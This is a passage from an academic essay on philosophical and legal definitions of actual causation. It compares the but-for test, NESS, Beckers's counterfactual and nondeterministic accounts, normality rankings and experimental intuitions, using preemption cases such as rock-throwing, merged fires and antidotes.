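The treatment of the rupture is harder to defend. Billy's rock contributed nothing to the shattering and B's command deleted nothing, but the ruptured pipe heated the core throughout. In our variant, the core had to warm by 1,050 degrees to reach the threshold, and 350 of those came from the rupture before the cooling system failed. Nothing stopped the rupture from having its effect, so it seems wrong to call it preempted.

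The labels depend only on which fault came second. If the cooling system had failed at 5 seconds and the pipe had ruptured at 15, the rupture would be the primary cause and the cooling failure the backup. Under this rule, someone who damaged the pipe could avoid being named the primary cause just by acting first. This reverses the database case, where the first deletion was the cause and the second was the backup.

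The paper says that the rupture contributed to the rise in temperature, but it considers only primary causes and leaves indirect ones for later work. Khan and Lespérance's definition suggests counting the rupture as an indirect cause of the combination of both faults, because the cooling failure could bring about that combination only because the pipe had already ruptured. But in our variant the rupture would then be both an indirect cause of the overheating and a backup to its primary cause.

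Even in the paper's own record, the rupture and the cooling failure are both but-for causes of the overheating. Once we leave out the repair that is no longer possible, the core would have reached only 555 degrees at 26 seconds without the rupture.

Our variant gives the same answer if we choose an earlier deadline. Suppose the outcome is that the core reaches 1,000 degrees within 30 seconds. Without the cooling failure, the core would have been at 825 degrees by then, and without the rupture, at 775. Both faults pass the plain but-for test, and neither is a backup. If the harm depends on how quickly the core overheated, for example because the staff had only 30 seconds to leave, calling both faults causes describes them better than calling one the cause and the other its backup.

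## Asking whether the action was part of a sufficient set

Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have been enough to destroy it. As with the match and the lightning, neither fire is a backup for the other, and under the but-for test, neither of the people who set them caused the damage. Lawyers handle such cases by asking whether each fire was part of a set of conditions that was enough to destroy the house. We can use the same question to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's if we are careful about what we include in the set.

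### Two fires in court

The best-known American case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, from 1920. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, recounts that sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which joined another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire alone would have done all the damage, but the court still treated the railway as a cause. Owen (1927) dealt with almost the same facts in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co*, where two fires joined 940 feet north of that plaintiff's property. Owen accepted the jury's finding that each fire was a legal cause of the property's destruction.

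The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law (called Restatements) influence many courts, has made this result a rule. When each of several acts alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. The words "at the same time" limit the rule to cases like the merged fires. If the second fire was an hour behind the first, it would have burned the house an hour later, so the rule doesn't apply. A court could still find that the first fire was a but-for cause, but only by defining the harm as the house burning when it did.

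Older Restatements required a defendant's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and some plaintiffs took this as a looser test for any harm with several possible causes. The Tenth Circuit (2009), a US federal appeals court, rejected that reading in *June v. Union Carbide*, where people with cancer and thyroid disease blamed radiation from a site at Uravan, Colorado. They had to show either that they would not have fallen ill without the radiation, or that the radiation, alone or with other factors, would have made them ill. Showing that radiation can cause cancer was not enough.

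Kafker (2021), in *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another*, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from Massachusetts negligence law. He kept an exception for multiple sufficient causes because it would be unjust to clear two people who each set a fire that was enough to cause the harm. The but-for test still decides most negligence cases in Massachusetts, including those with several alleged causes. In *Doull*, a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose a blockage in a patient's lungs. An expert testified that the resulting disease was probably months old by then and that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. The jury found that the negligence did not cause the patient's death.

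The U.S. Supreme Court kept the but-for test in a harder case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had sold him. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" use of the drug sold. Two medical experts said that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it.

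The Court held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. It compared two baseball games that each begin with a home run by the visiting team's first batter. If the visitors win 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but if they win 5–2, it would be odd to say so, because they would have won without it.

The government argued that the heroin only had to contribute to a mixture of drugs that was itself a but-for cause. The Court rejected this argument, partly because the government couldn't say how large the contribution had to be. It left open what to do when two causes are each enough, such as a fatal stabbing and a fatal shooting at the same moment, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

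Australian courts for a time took another approach, treating causation as a matter of common sense. The High Court did so in *March v Stramare* (1991), where a drunk and speeding driver hit a truck parked at night, with its hazard lights on, in the centre lane of a six-lane road. The Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* suggests that this approach may be in decline, and Carter Newell's *The ‘but for’ test of causation in Australian law* reports that courts now start with the but-for test.

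The parked truck raises a different problem from the fires. There would have been no collision without the truck, and presumably none if the driver had been sober, so the but-for test counts both the truck and the driver's drunkenness as causes. Common sense may help a court choose between them, and it is enough to conclude that Suzy broke the bottle, but it isn't a method for settling cases where people disagree.

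### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a spark sets fire to a barn full of dry hay. The spark is insufficient, because the barn would not have burned if the hay had been wet. The spark, the dry hay and the air are together sufficient, and the spark is a necessary part of that set because the hay and air alone would not have burned. The set is unnecessary, because lightning could have burned the barn instead.

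In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if some set of conditions that actually held was sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that condition. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) traces both ideas to a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

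In the case of the merged fires, the first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn the house down. The timber and wind alone were not, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason. Each fire was necessary for its own set to be sufficient, which Wright calls weak necessity. Neither fire was necessary for the house to burn, so neither had what he calls strong necessity, which the but-for test requires.

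This looks like the regularity theory that Lewis rejected because it seemed to count backups as causes. Wright answers that a set is sufficient only if it satisfies every condition of a causal law, and that the law has to run from cause to effect. A falling barometer may let us infer that a storm is coming, but no causal law leads from the barometer to the storm. A fire burns a house down only if the house is still standing when the fire arrives, so a fire that arrives an hour too late isn't part of a sufficient set.

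#### When no single cause is enough

NESS also covers cases in which no single act is enough to produce the outcome. In an example that the Tenth Circuit takes from the Restatement, Able, Baker and Charlie each lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the car falls. One person's push would not move it over the kerb, but any two pushes would. Able's push fails the but-for test because Baker's and Charlie's pushes were enough without it. Under NESS, Able's push is a cause because it and Baker's push were enough together, and Baker's alone was not. The same reasoning applies to the other two pushes.

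The court applies the same reasoning to asbestos. To use our own numbers, suppose 8 units of exposure are enough to cause illness, and a worker who becomes ill received 3 units from each of four factories. Without the first factory, the other three still provide 9 units, so the first isn't a but-for cause. But the first factory and two others also provide 9 units, while those two alone provide only 6, so the first factory is a NESS cause.

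The answer is less clear if one factory provided 10 units and another provided 3. The larger exposure was enough alone, so the smaller one seems unnecessary. But if the set includes only 5 of the 10 units, the other factory's 3 are needed to reach the threshold. The Tenth Circuit noted that the Restatement doesn't specify whether a set can include part of someone's contribution, and left the question open. If it can, nearly any contribution could count as a cause. The Restatement partly addresses this by excusing defendants whose contribution to a sufficient set was trivial.

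Some things are therefore causes under NESS but not under *Burrage*. Suppose a man takes three drugs and any two would have killed him. Each drug is a NESS cause of his death, as with the three people and the car. But no drug was enough alone, and he would still have died if any one had been missing, so none of the sellers would face the 20-year minimum. NESS also gives a different answer from the Court's about the 5–2 baseball game. Three runs were enough to beat two, and the opening home run was a necessary part of a set of three, so it was a cause of the victory.

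I think the Court is right about how people use "results from", but that usage doesn't show the home run had no causal role. The home run added to the score, whereas Billy's rock never touched the bottle. A statute may reasonably require more than a causal role before it adds 20 years to a sentence.

### The step that excludes Billy

To apply NESS to the rocks, we need an exact definition of a sufficient set. Beckers treats each equation in a causal model as a combination of causal laws. A group of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whenever those values hold, whatever the other variables are. Then C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there are other values W = w, possibly none, such that:

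- (M, u) ⊨ C = c ∧ W = w, so that everything in the set actually held;
- {C = c, W = w} is sufficient for E = e;
- W = w is not sufficient for E = e.

One event is a NESS cause of another if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from the first to the second. Lewis also used chains, but each of his links had to pass the but-for test, and the last link failed that test for Suzy's rock. In a NESS chain, each event only has to be a necessary part of some set that is sufficient for the next event.

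In the three-variable model, where BS = ST ∨ BT, each throw is sufficient for the shattering, so NESS counts both as causes. In the five-variable model, where SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH, if both people throw, the chain from ST reaches BS through SH, while the chain from BT stops at BH because SH makes BH false.

| Link | Set it needs | Did the set hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw to her hit | ST = 1 | Yes |
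| Suzy's hit to the shattering | SH = 1 | Yes |
| Billy's throw to his hit | BT = 1 and SH = 0 | No, SH was 1 |
| Billy's hit to the shattering | BH = 1 | No, BH was 0 |

Billy's chain fails at its first step, from his throw to his rock hitting the bottle. His throw would have led to a hit only if Suzy's rock had not already hit the bottle, and it had. His throw doesn't even help explain why his rock did not hit, since Suzy's hit was enough to prevent a hit by Billy's rock.

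NESS also avoids a mistake that remained in Halpern and Pearl's updated definition. That definition correctly ruled out loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause. But suppose the third man shot the prisoner only because the loader's partner didn't shoot. Beckers gives an example with this structure, and the updated definition counts the loading as a cause. NESS does not, because every member of a sufficient set must actually have held, and a loaded gun is part of such a set only if someone fires it.

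### Adding a difference-making condition

NESS gives the wrong answer when only Billy throws and his rock breaks the bottle. Suzy's not throwing is sufficient for her rock not to hit (SH = 0). Her rock not hitting and Billy's throw are together sufficient for his rock to hit, but his throw alone is not. His rock hitting is sufficient for the bottle to shatter. This chain makes Suzy's not throwing a NESS cause of the shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

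NESS gives a similar result in Hall's boulder example. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking was enough for him to walk on unhurt, so NESS counts the boulder as a cause of his walking on, even though he would have walked on without it.

Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a condition that excludes both. Under their definition, C = c causes the outcome only if it is a NESS cause of it and some alternative value of C would not have been. Suzy's not throwing is excluded because throwing would also have been a NESS cause of the shattering. But the condition also wrongly excludes Suzy's throw in the original story, a case of ordinary preemption, because if she had not thrown, her not throwing would have been a NESS cause of the shattering.

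The Counterfactual NESS definition weakens the condition by looking at how each alternative leads to the outcome. A path is the list of variables that a chain passes through between the cause and the outcome. C = c is a cause of E = e if:

- C = c is a NESS cause of E = e along some path p;
- for some other value c′, if we set C to c′, then C = c′ is not a NESS cause of E = e along p, or along any path that uses only variables in p.

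This gives different answers for Suzy's throwing and her not throwing.

| What Suzy did | Actual path | Path if she had done the opposite | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threw | SH | SH, BH | Yes |
| Did not throw | SH, BH | SH | No |

In the first row, the alternative path includes Billy's hit, which played no part in the actual path. Suzy's throw therefore made a difference to how the bottle broke, even though it would have broken anyway. In the second row, the alternative path includes only part of the actual one, so her not throwing fails the condition. The boulder fails in the same way, because the actual path runs through the hiker's ducking, and without the boulder the hiker walks on with no intermediate step.

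#### What the condition doesn't fix

The repair is incomplete. Suppose again that Suzy doesn't throw, but now she would have missed if she had. Her rock hits only if she throws and her aim is good, so if she had thrown, her bad aim alone would have been sufficient for the rock not to hit. Her throw would therefore not have been a NESS cause of the shattering along any path. Her not throwing then passes the difference-making condition and counts as a cause. This makes little sense, since whether she threw mattered even less in this case.

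The definition also can't solve the second antidote case, where an assassin adds poison only because there is already an antidote in the coffee. To see why, compare it with an example of early preemption that Beckers takes from Hitchcock. A trainee assassin shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. The equations for the two stories are:

- Death = Trainee shoots ∨ Supervisor shoots, and Supervisor shoots = ¬Trainee shoots
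- Survival = Antidote ∨ No poison, and No poison = ¬Antidote

The two pairs of equations are the same apart from the names, and so are the actual values. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat both cases the same way, and Counterfactual NESS counts both the shot and the antidote as causes. Yet most people would say that the trainee's shot caused the death and that the antidote did not cause the survival. Matching both judgments requires further information, such as Halpern's ranking of situations by how normal they are.

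### Deleting the backup's link

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) returns to the but-for test but applies it to a simplified model that ignores the backup. Equations in a nondeterministic model can give several possible values, rather than exactly one as in an ordinary causal model, so one can delete a link without deciding what the missing variable would have done.

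When we delete the link from one variable to another, the new equation gives every value that the old one could have given for the inputs that remain. For example, BS = SH ∨ BH says that the bottle shatters if either rock hits it. If we delete the link from BH to BS, the equation becomes:

- BS = 1 if SH = 1
- BS ∈ {0, 1} if SH = 0

The bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits, whatever Billy's rock does, but the model no longer determines what happens to the bottle if her rock doesn't hit. We then set ST to 0, meaning that Suzy doesn't throw. Her rock doesn't hit, so the bottle might survive, and her throw is a cause.

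We can delete a link only if doing so leaves no other route from the first variable to the second. The actual values of the remaining inputs must also be sufficient, under the equations, for the actual result. This second condition uses the idea of a sufficient set again. The table shows whether each link in the rock model meets both conditions.

| Link to delete | Do the remaining inputs guarantee what happened? | Allowed? |
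|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw to her hit | No, nothing else determines her hit | No |
| Billy's throw to his hit | Yes, Suzy's hit ensures that his rock does not hit | Yes |
| Suzy's hit to Billy's hit | No, his throw alone leaves this open | No |
| Suzy's hit to the shattering | No, the bottle might survive if Billy's rock does not hit | No |
| Billy's hit to the shattering | Yes, Suzy's hit ensures it | Yes |

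Billy's throw is not a cause of the shattering. In the original model, the bottle shatters even without his throw. Both permitted deletions cut the only route from his throw to the bottle, so after either one, changing his throw can't affect the shattering.

For the merged fires, we can delete the second fire's link because the first fire still guarantees that the house burns. With that link deleted, the house might survive without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second fire is a cause too. The definition also correctly implies that if Suzy doesn't throw and would have missed, her not throwing isn't a cause of the shattering. Billy's rock would still break the bottle if she threw, so no permitted deletion makes the shattering depend on whether she throws.

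Beckers argues that what happens in a model we know to be wrong still matters, because we are rarely sure of any model. The one we use is usually the simplest that fits our observations and experiments, and a model with fewer links and more possible results might also fit them. We can therefore learn something useful from a causal claim about which links are real. If the outcome depends on an action in one of these models with fewer links, there must be a route from the action to the outcome.

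This gives a reason for ignoring the backup, which the other definitions mostly lack. But it requires a very broad sense of "might". In the simplified model above, if Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle might survive even though Billy's rock hits it. That is at least as strange as the supposition in Halpern's modified version that Billy's accurate throw misses. If we instead delete the link from Billy's throw to his hit, his rock might miss, as in the modified version. Beckers accepts that models become less plausible as we delete more links. The verdict on Suzy therefore doesn't mean that the bottle had any realistic chance of surviving.

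### Whether we have to know the answer first

These definitions exclude Billy's throw because his rock did not hit the bottle, so they face the same objection as Halpern and Pearl's definition, that we must already know which process ran to completion. In the three-variable model, both throws count as causes under NESS and under Beckers's deletions.

The reply is again that we need only the order of events and a general rule about rocks and bottles. NESS gives the right answer in the moment-by-moment model because Billy's throw could lead to a hit only if the bottle were still intact at the second moment.

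The reply also works for trumping, provided we know the right law. If all we know is that soldiers advance when someone orders them to, the major's order and the sergeant's both count as NESS causes. To learn that the major's order takes priority, we need to see what the soldiers do when the two orders conflict. If the major's order does take priority, the sergeant's is sufficient only when the major is silent. Here the major also gave an order, so the sergeant's order was not a NESS cause.

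However, a correct rule can still be too coarse. In the command version of the database case, the rule from the situation calculus implies that the table is missing after step 5 if it was missing before or if B sends a delete command. B did send one, which is enough under this rule to guarantee that the table is missing afterwards. B's command therefore counts as a cause under NESS, although it deleted nothing. To exclude it, we have to add a variable for whether the command removed a table, which happens only if there is a table to remove. An investigator who knows to check this can do so using the log and the database's documentation.

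The objection is much stronger when nobody can observe the process. Kohn imagines that Ellen, who has asthma, has lunch with two co-workers who have COVID-19. The first doesn't know she is infected, but the second knows and comes anyway. Ellen catches the virus and dies. Kohn argues that Ellen's estate could win under the two-fires rule by showing that exposure to the second co-worker was sufficient to infect her.

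This case is like the two fires if virus from both co-workers infected Ellen and either infection would have killed her. If virus from the first co-worker infected her before the second's could, the second co-worker is more like Billy. We can use NESS to identify which fact would decide the case, but after an ordinary lunch we may have no way to find it out.

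## Checking whether a verdict is right

Ellen's lunch was hard to judge because a fact was missing. In other cases everyone knows the facts and the definitions still disagree. Under Halpern's modified definition, the match and the lightning are a joint cause of the forest fire, while under NESS each is a cause by itself. More evidence about the fire wouldn't settle the disagreement. A proof wouldn't either, because it can show that two definitions agree on some class of cases, or that one needs less computation, but not that either is the correct account of causation. Researchers have had to rely on other checks, most commonly testing definitions against a stock of short stories.

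### Textbook examples

Someone proposes a definition of causation, someone else finds a story where it gives a verdict that most people reject, and the first person amends the definition. Halpern and Pearl amended theirs this way in 2005, after the story of the loaded gun. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, call the method "textbook example guided analysis refinement" and doubt that it will ever end, since no formal requirement marks a definition as finished. They want to analyse failures for which stories about two rocks give little guidance, such as an overdose from a pain-medication pump. The pump may have run slightly fast, the safety cut-off may have reacted slowly, and the patient may have been unusually sensitive to the drug.

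Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010), in *Actual causation*, object that the method generalises from intuitions about an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible cases. Arithmetic supports this objection, since an outcome with two two-valued inputs can have 16 different equations, and the rock, fire and antidote examples all use the same one. With five inputs there are more than four billion. Larger cases also raise new puzzles, as the election example did when a third candidate entered. Glymour and colleagues think a correct account of actual causation is possible, but that the standard methods will not lead to it.

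Examples are still useful, mainly for refuting definitions. A single example is enough to show that a definition is wrong if it identifies Billy's throw as the cause instead of Suzy's. Getting that example right is much weaker evidence for a definition, which may fail on the next one. A good record on examples is therefore a weak reason to prefer one definition to another, though philosophers still offer it. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, defend their theory on the ground that it fits our causal judgments better than its rivals do.

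### Two lamps that are always on together

Gössler and colleagues prefer to start with general requirements and derive a definition from them. One requirement is that equivalent models give the same causes, and they show that Halpern's modified definition violates it.

Three dials, A, B and C, each set to −1, 0 or 1, control two lamps. The first lamp is on when at least two dials match. The second lamp is on when at least one of the three values is unused. The dials control the second lamp through three detectors, N₋₁, N₀ and N₁, each of which equals 1 when no dial shows its value. The lamps always agree, because three dials leave one of the three values unused exactly when at least two dials match. Suppose A is at 1 and both B and C are at −1.

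| Change | First lamp | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | On | On |
| Turn B to 0 | Off | Off |
| Turn A to 0 | On | On |
| Turn A to 0, hold N₁ at 0 | On (it has no detectors) | Off |

The settings of B and C are causes of both lamps being on. The setting of A is a cause only of the second lamp being on, because only that lamp's model has a detector to hold fixed.

However, the requirement must specify what makes two models equivalent. The three-variable and five-variable models of the rocks also match on which throws break the bottle, and so does a model in which Billy's rock arrives first. If that were enough for equivalence, Suzy and Billy would have to receive the same verdict and nobody could solve preemption. Gössler and colleagues leave the choice of equivalence open. A reasonable choice is to count two models as equivalent only if they also match on the intermediate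 events that someone could observe or interrupt. Different verdicts for the lamps are then defensible if N₁ is a physical detector that could jam, but not if it is only a convenient way of writing the equation.

### Two stories with the same equation

The opposite problem arises when one model fits two stories that seem to require different verdicts. One example is the forest fire and the unnecessary antidote, a story in which the assassin decides not to use the poison.

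| Story | First input | Second input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | Lightning strikes | Arsonist drops a match | Forest burns |
| Antidote | Assassin withholds the poison | Bodyguard adds an antidote | Victim survives |

In both stories, either input is enough for the outcome, and both inputs are present. Many people accept that the match was a cause of the fire, at least jointly with the lightning, but most deny that the antidote was a cause of the survival. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can't match both judgments.

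#### Adding what is normal

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) respond by adding to the model a ranking of situations by how normal they are. They write s ≽ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′. Situation s is more normal if some variables have more typical values in s than in s′ and none has a less typical value. If each situation is more typical in some respect, the two usually can't be compared.

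They then add one condition to the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. To show that an action was a cause under that definition, we have to find a situation, called the witness, in which changing the action removes the outcome. The added condition is that the witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened.

Suppose that lightning, dropped matches, poison and antidotes are all atypical. The witness for the match has no match and no lightning, which is more normal than the actual situation, so the match is a cause. The witness for the antidote has poison in the coffee and no antidote. The missing antidote makes it more typical and the poison makes it less typical, so it can't be ranked as more or less normal than what actually happened, and the antidote is not a cause.

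The ranking also gives degrees of causation. One cause is better than another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's. This explains why people blame a fire on a lit match and ignore the oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they might well blame the oxygen.

"Normal" here can mean what happens most often, what morality or the law requires, what a company's policy says, or how a heart or an engine is supposed to work. These can conflict. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is quite typical of assassins, and Halpern and Hitchcock answered that it is still wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. Both the objection and the answer are true, and the verdict on the antidote depends on which one the modeller uses to decide what counts as normal.

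Halpern and Hitchcock apply their method to a case in which flowers die in hot weather after a neighbour doesn't water them. Philosophers have variously held that such omissions are never causes, that they always are, that they are causes of a secondary kind, and that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent all four views by changing the ranking. This helps to explain the disagreement, but it also means the method can't be used to check which view is right, and they don't claim that it can. In their view, actual causation is a specialised notion for assigning responsibility afterwards, so they expect it to depend partly on norms. Whoever chooses a ranking has to defend it, as with the choice of variables.

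#### Adding the missing variable

In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald objects that if what caused what depends partly on a department's rules about who may take pens, causation is no longer a feature of the world independent of us. She argues that the antidote story needs no ranking, because the shared equation leaves out part of the story.

McDonald's rule concerns variables that lie between a cause and an outcome. Some carry the whole effect. When Suzy is the only one who throws, her throw affects the bottle only through her rock hitting it, so a model can safely omit the hit. Others carry only part of the effect, so the outcome's equation must also include the earlier variable. McDonald calls these partially mediating variables and requires a model to include every one that could be added on its own without making the model inaccurate.

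For the antidote, the missing variable is whether any poison was neutralised. With NP for "no poison", AN for the antidote, N for neutralisation and SV for survival:

- N = AN ∧ ¬NP
- SV = NP ∨ N

The antidote can affect survival only through N, and only if there is poison. But adding poison changes N from its actual value of 0, and the definition McDonald uses excludes contingencies that change a variable on the path being tested. The antidote is therefore not a cause.

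These equations again match those of another story, this time the rock-throwing one. The absence of poison corresponds to Suzy's throw, the antidote to Billy's throw, and neutralisation to Billy's rock hitting the bottle. This match is not a problem, because the antidote and Billy's throw were both backups that had no effect. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the same extra variable in a footnote and call it arguably the better solution.

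The rule also explains why the three-variable model is inadequate for the rocks case. Whether Billy's rock hits the bottle depends partly on Suzy's throw, and whether the bottle shatters depends on both his hit and her throw, so the model must include a variable for his hit. In the command version of the database case, the rule also requires a variable for whether B's command removed a table. Investigators who add these variables are therefore following a general principle, not merely adjusting the model until it identifies the right party as the cause.

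McDonald's rule doesn't settle the second antidote case, in which the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Even when the model includes neutralisation, the antidote counts as a cause of survival. She suggests that this verdict may be correct, and that people resist it because the bodyguard deserves no credit for removing a danger that the antidote created.

She also concedes that it can be hard to tell whether a model satisfies the rule, and that a counterintuitive verdict is one sign of a missing variable. Used that way, the rule can't correct an intuition, but it does require anyone who rejects a verdict to name the event that the model left out.

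### How much poison makes a cause

Another way to test a definition is to check whether it distinguishes a preempted action from an overdetermining one. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) gives an example in which one full dose of a poison is enough to kill Bob. Jane gives him half a dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies.

Under Halpern's modified definition, whether Jane's half dose is part of a cause of Bob's death depends on what Julie could have done instead. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a but-for cause, because Jane's half dose alone would not have killed Bob. Jane's dose is then not part of a joint cause, because a joint cause can't include anything superfluous. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, changing either person's action alone would not save Bob, while changing both would.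 Jane's dose is then part of a joint cause, even though she and Julie acted the same way in both cases.

The amounts produce further oddities. In each row below, everyone could have given any dose or none.

| Jane's dose | Other doses | Is Jane a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Julie 99% | Yes |
| 50% | Julie 100% | No |
| 99% | Julie 100% | No |
| 50% | Mary 99%, Mia 99% | Part of a joint cause |

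Jane counts as part of a cause when she supplies a hundredth of a lethal dose, but not when she supplies almost a whole lethal dose. If Mary and Mia replace Julie, Jane becomes part of a cause, even though her share of the total falls from a third to a fifth.

Dyrkolbotn concludes that preemption must be proved. If an action would have passed the but-for test once other causes were removed, we should count it as a cause unless some fact shows that it was blocked. That fact can't simply be that another action was a cause, or any two overdetermining causes could rule each other out. There is such a fact for Billy's throw. To make the bottle's shattering depend on his throw, we have to remove Suzy's, and then his rock hits. His rock didn't actually hit, which is evidence that he was blocked. There is no such fact for Jane. To make Bob's death depend on her, we need only reduce Julie's dose,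 and a large dose doesn't stop a small one from working.

The 2005 definition counts Jane as a cause but violates the principle in a more elaborate case, where two doses of antidote together act as a poison. Dyrkolbotn knew of no widely accepted definition in the Halpern-Pearl tradition that satisfies it. The principle is still useful as a presumption. For example, it implies that the ruptured pipe in the reactor was a cause and not a preempted backup, since nothing blocked it. But it depends on the assumption that Jane's half dose contributed to the death, so someone who thinks Julie's dose alone killed Bob will not accept it as a neutral test.

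### What people judge when researchers ask them

Philosophers usually consult their own intuitions, and experiments can show how widely other people share them. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist then needs to write down a message but has no pens left. On a scale from −3 to 3, people on average gave 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both actions.

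When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller. The professor averaged 4.05 and the assistant 2.51, and since 4 is the midpoint, the result gives little support for blaming the professor. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant had done nothing different, so people seem to judge candidate causes partly by comparing them. Norms therefore influence causal judgments, though this doesn't show that they should.

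Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tested counterfactual thinking more directly, with clips of colliding balls. Some people judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate, and others judged whether the second ball would have gone through without the first. Their answers matched closely. When several balls could have been the cause, the researchers also had to consider how the outcome came about. If a ball knocks the target through the gate just ahead of a backup, it changes how that happens, even though the target would have gone through anyway.

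*A question of detail* (2021) reports a similar pattern for preemption stories. People's choice of the actual cause matched their counterfactual judgments when the counterfactual question was about the specific event as it happened. The two differed only when the question was less specific, such as whether the bottle would have broken at all without Suzy.

This suggests that ordinary people apply something like the but-for test to a finely described outcome. That is a plausible description of their thinking, but Lewis's objection to using such a test as a definition still applies, because the test would also count Boddie's dinner as a cause of his death, since it changed the details of how he died.

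### Planted answers

Engineers often test a method on artificial data with known answers. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* tests a score called probabilistic causal impact this way. The score combines whether the outcome would have persisted with a feature unchanged and whether it would have changed with the feature altered. Halpern's definition requires that some set of facts, held fixed, reveals a dependence. The score instead averages over many such sets, so a computer can estimate it by sampling.

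The framework's running example is a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit of men only. The bank rejects Alice, who also has bad credit, so changing only her gender or only her credit would not have got her the loan. The case has the same structure as the rock example, with her gender in Suzy's place, her credit in Billy's, and a failed credit check in place of Billy's hit. The score ranks her credit above her gender when no facts are held fixed, but it correctly ranks her gender first when the sampled sets include the fact that she never failed a credit check.

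The main synthetic test used a model with four kinds of case: ordinary necessary and sufficient causes, overdetermination, preemption and irrelevant variables. The scores matched the expected verdict in all ten checks. However, the expected verdicts came from the theory of actual causality, and the framework includes a proof that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the feature is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The checks are therefore good evidence that the sampling works, which matters because exact search soon becomes too slow, but they are no evidence that Halpern's definition is right.

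This limit applies to all planted answers. A programmer can build a system in which one command deletes a table and a second runs after the table is gone, and everyone will agree that the first command caused the deletion. But in the case of the match and the lightning, someone has to choose a definition of "cause" before there is an answer to plant.

### Choosing a definition by its purpose

If intuitions and models can't settle whether a verdict is right, we might ask what causal claims are for. In *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's book, Rosenberg and Glymour say the ultimate aim is a theory people can apply in technology, law and everyday life. Halpern and Hitchcock mention two more specific proposals. One is that we use claims about actual causation to pick out suitable targets for correction, which would explain why people blame the professor and not the assistant. The other,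 from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, is that we use them to pick out dependences likely to hold in other circumstances too.

Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, defends the plain but-for test on the grounds that we value causal knowledge because it tells us what we can change. Controlled experiments and most statistical methods for finding causes test whether the outcome differs when the cause does. No rival definition has comparable support from scientific practice. Definitions designed to fit every intuition about preemption, one of which takes three pages to state, become too intricate to guide action reliably.

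He then challenges the intuitions themselves. He gave people five preemption stories and asked how strongly they agreed that the first event caused, enabled or prevented the outcome, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement). Each sample had about 40 people.

| First event | Backup | Outcome | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meteorite hits a window | A second meteorite just behind it | The window shatters | 2.24 |
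| A hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon, which goes to a new guest | The receptionist's stack of coupons | The new guest gets a free drink | 5.59 |
| A fielder catches a baseball hit towards the moon | Gravity | The ball doesn't reach the moon | 5.80 |
| A small country attacks first | A large country's planned invasion | War begins | 5.02 |
| Thunder ends a match early, and the leading player wins | He was about to win anyway | He wins | 4.62 |

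All five averages differed significantly from the neutral score of 4. People called the first event a cause only in the meteorite story. On Northcott's analysis, however, the stories share every structural feature that theories of causation treat as relevant, so some of these intuitions must be mistaken whichever theory we hold.

Northcott suggests that the mistaken judgment is the one about the meteorites. Backups are rare, so people rely on the rule of thumb that an event is a cause if that kind of event would normally produce the outcome. The rule gives the wrong verdict when there is a backup, unless the story makes it obvious that the outcome was inevitable. On this view, the impression that Suzy broke the bottle is like an optical illusion, which persists even after we know better. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall think such a firm intuition cannot be explained away. Northcott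 replies that people are just as firm in denying that the fielder is a cause.

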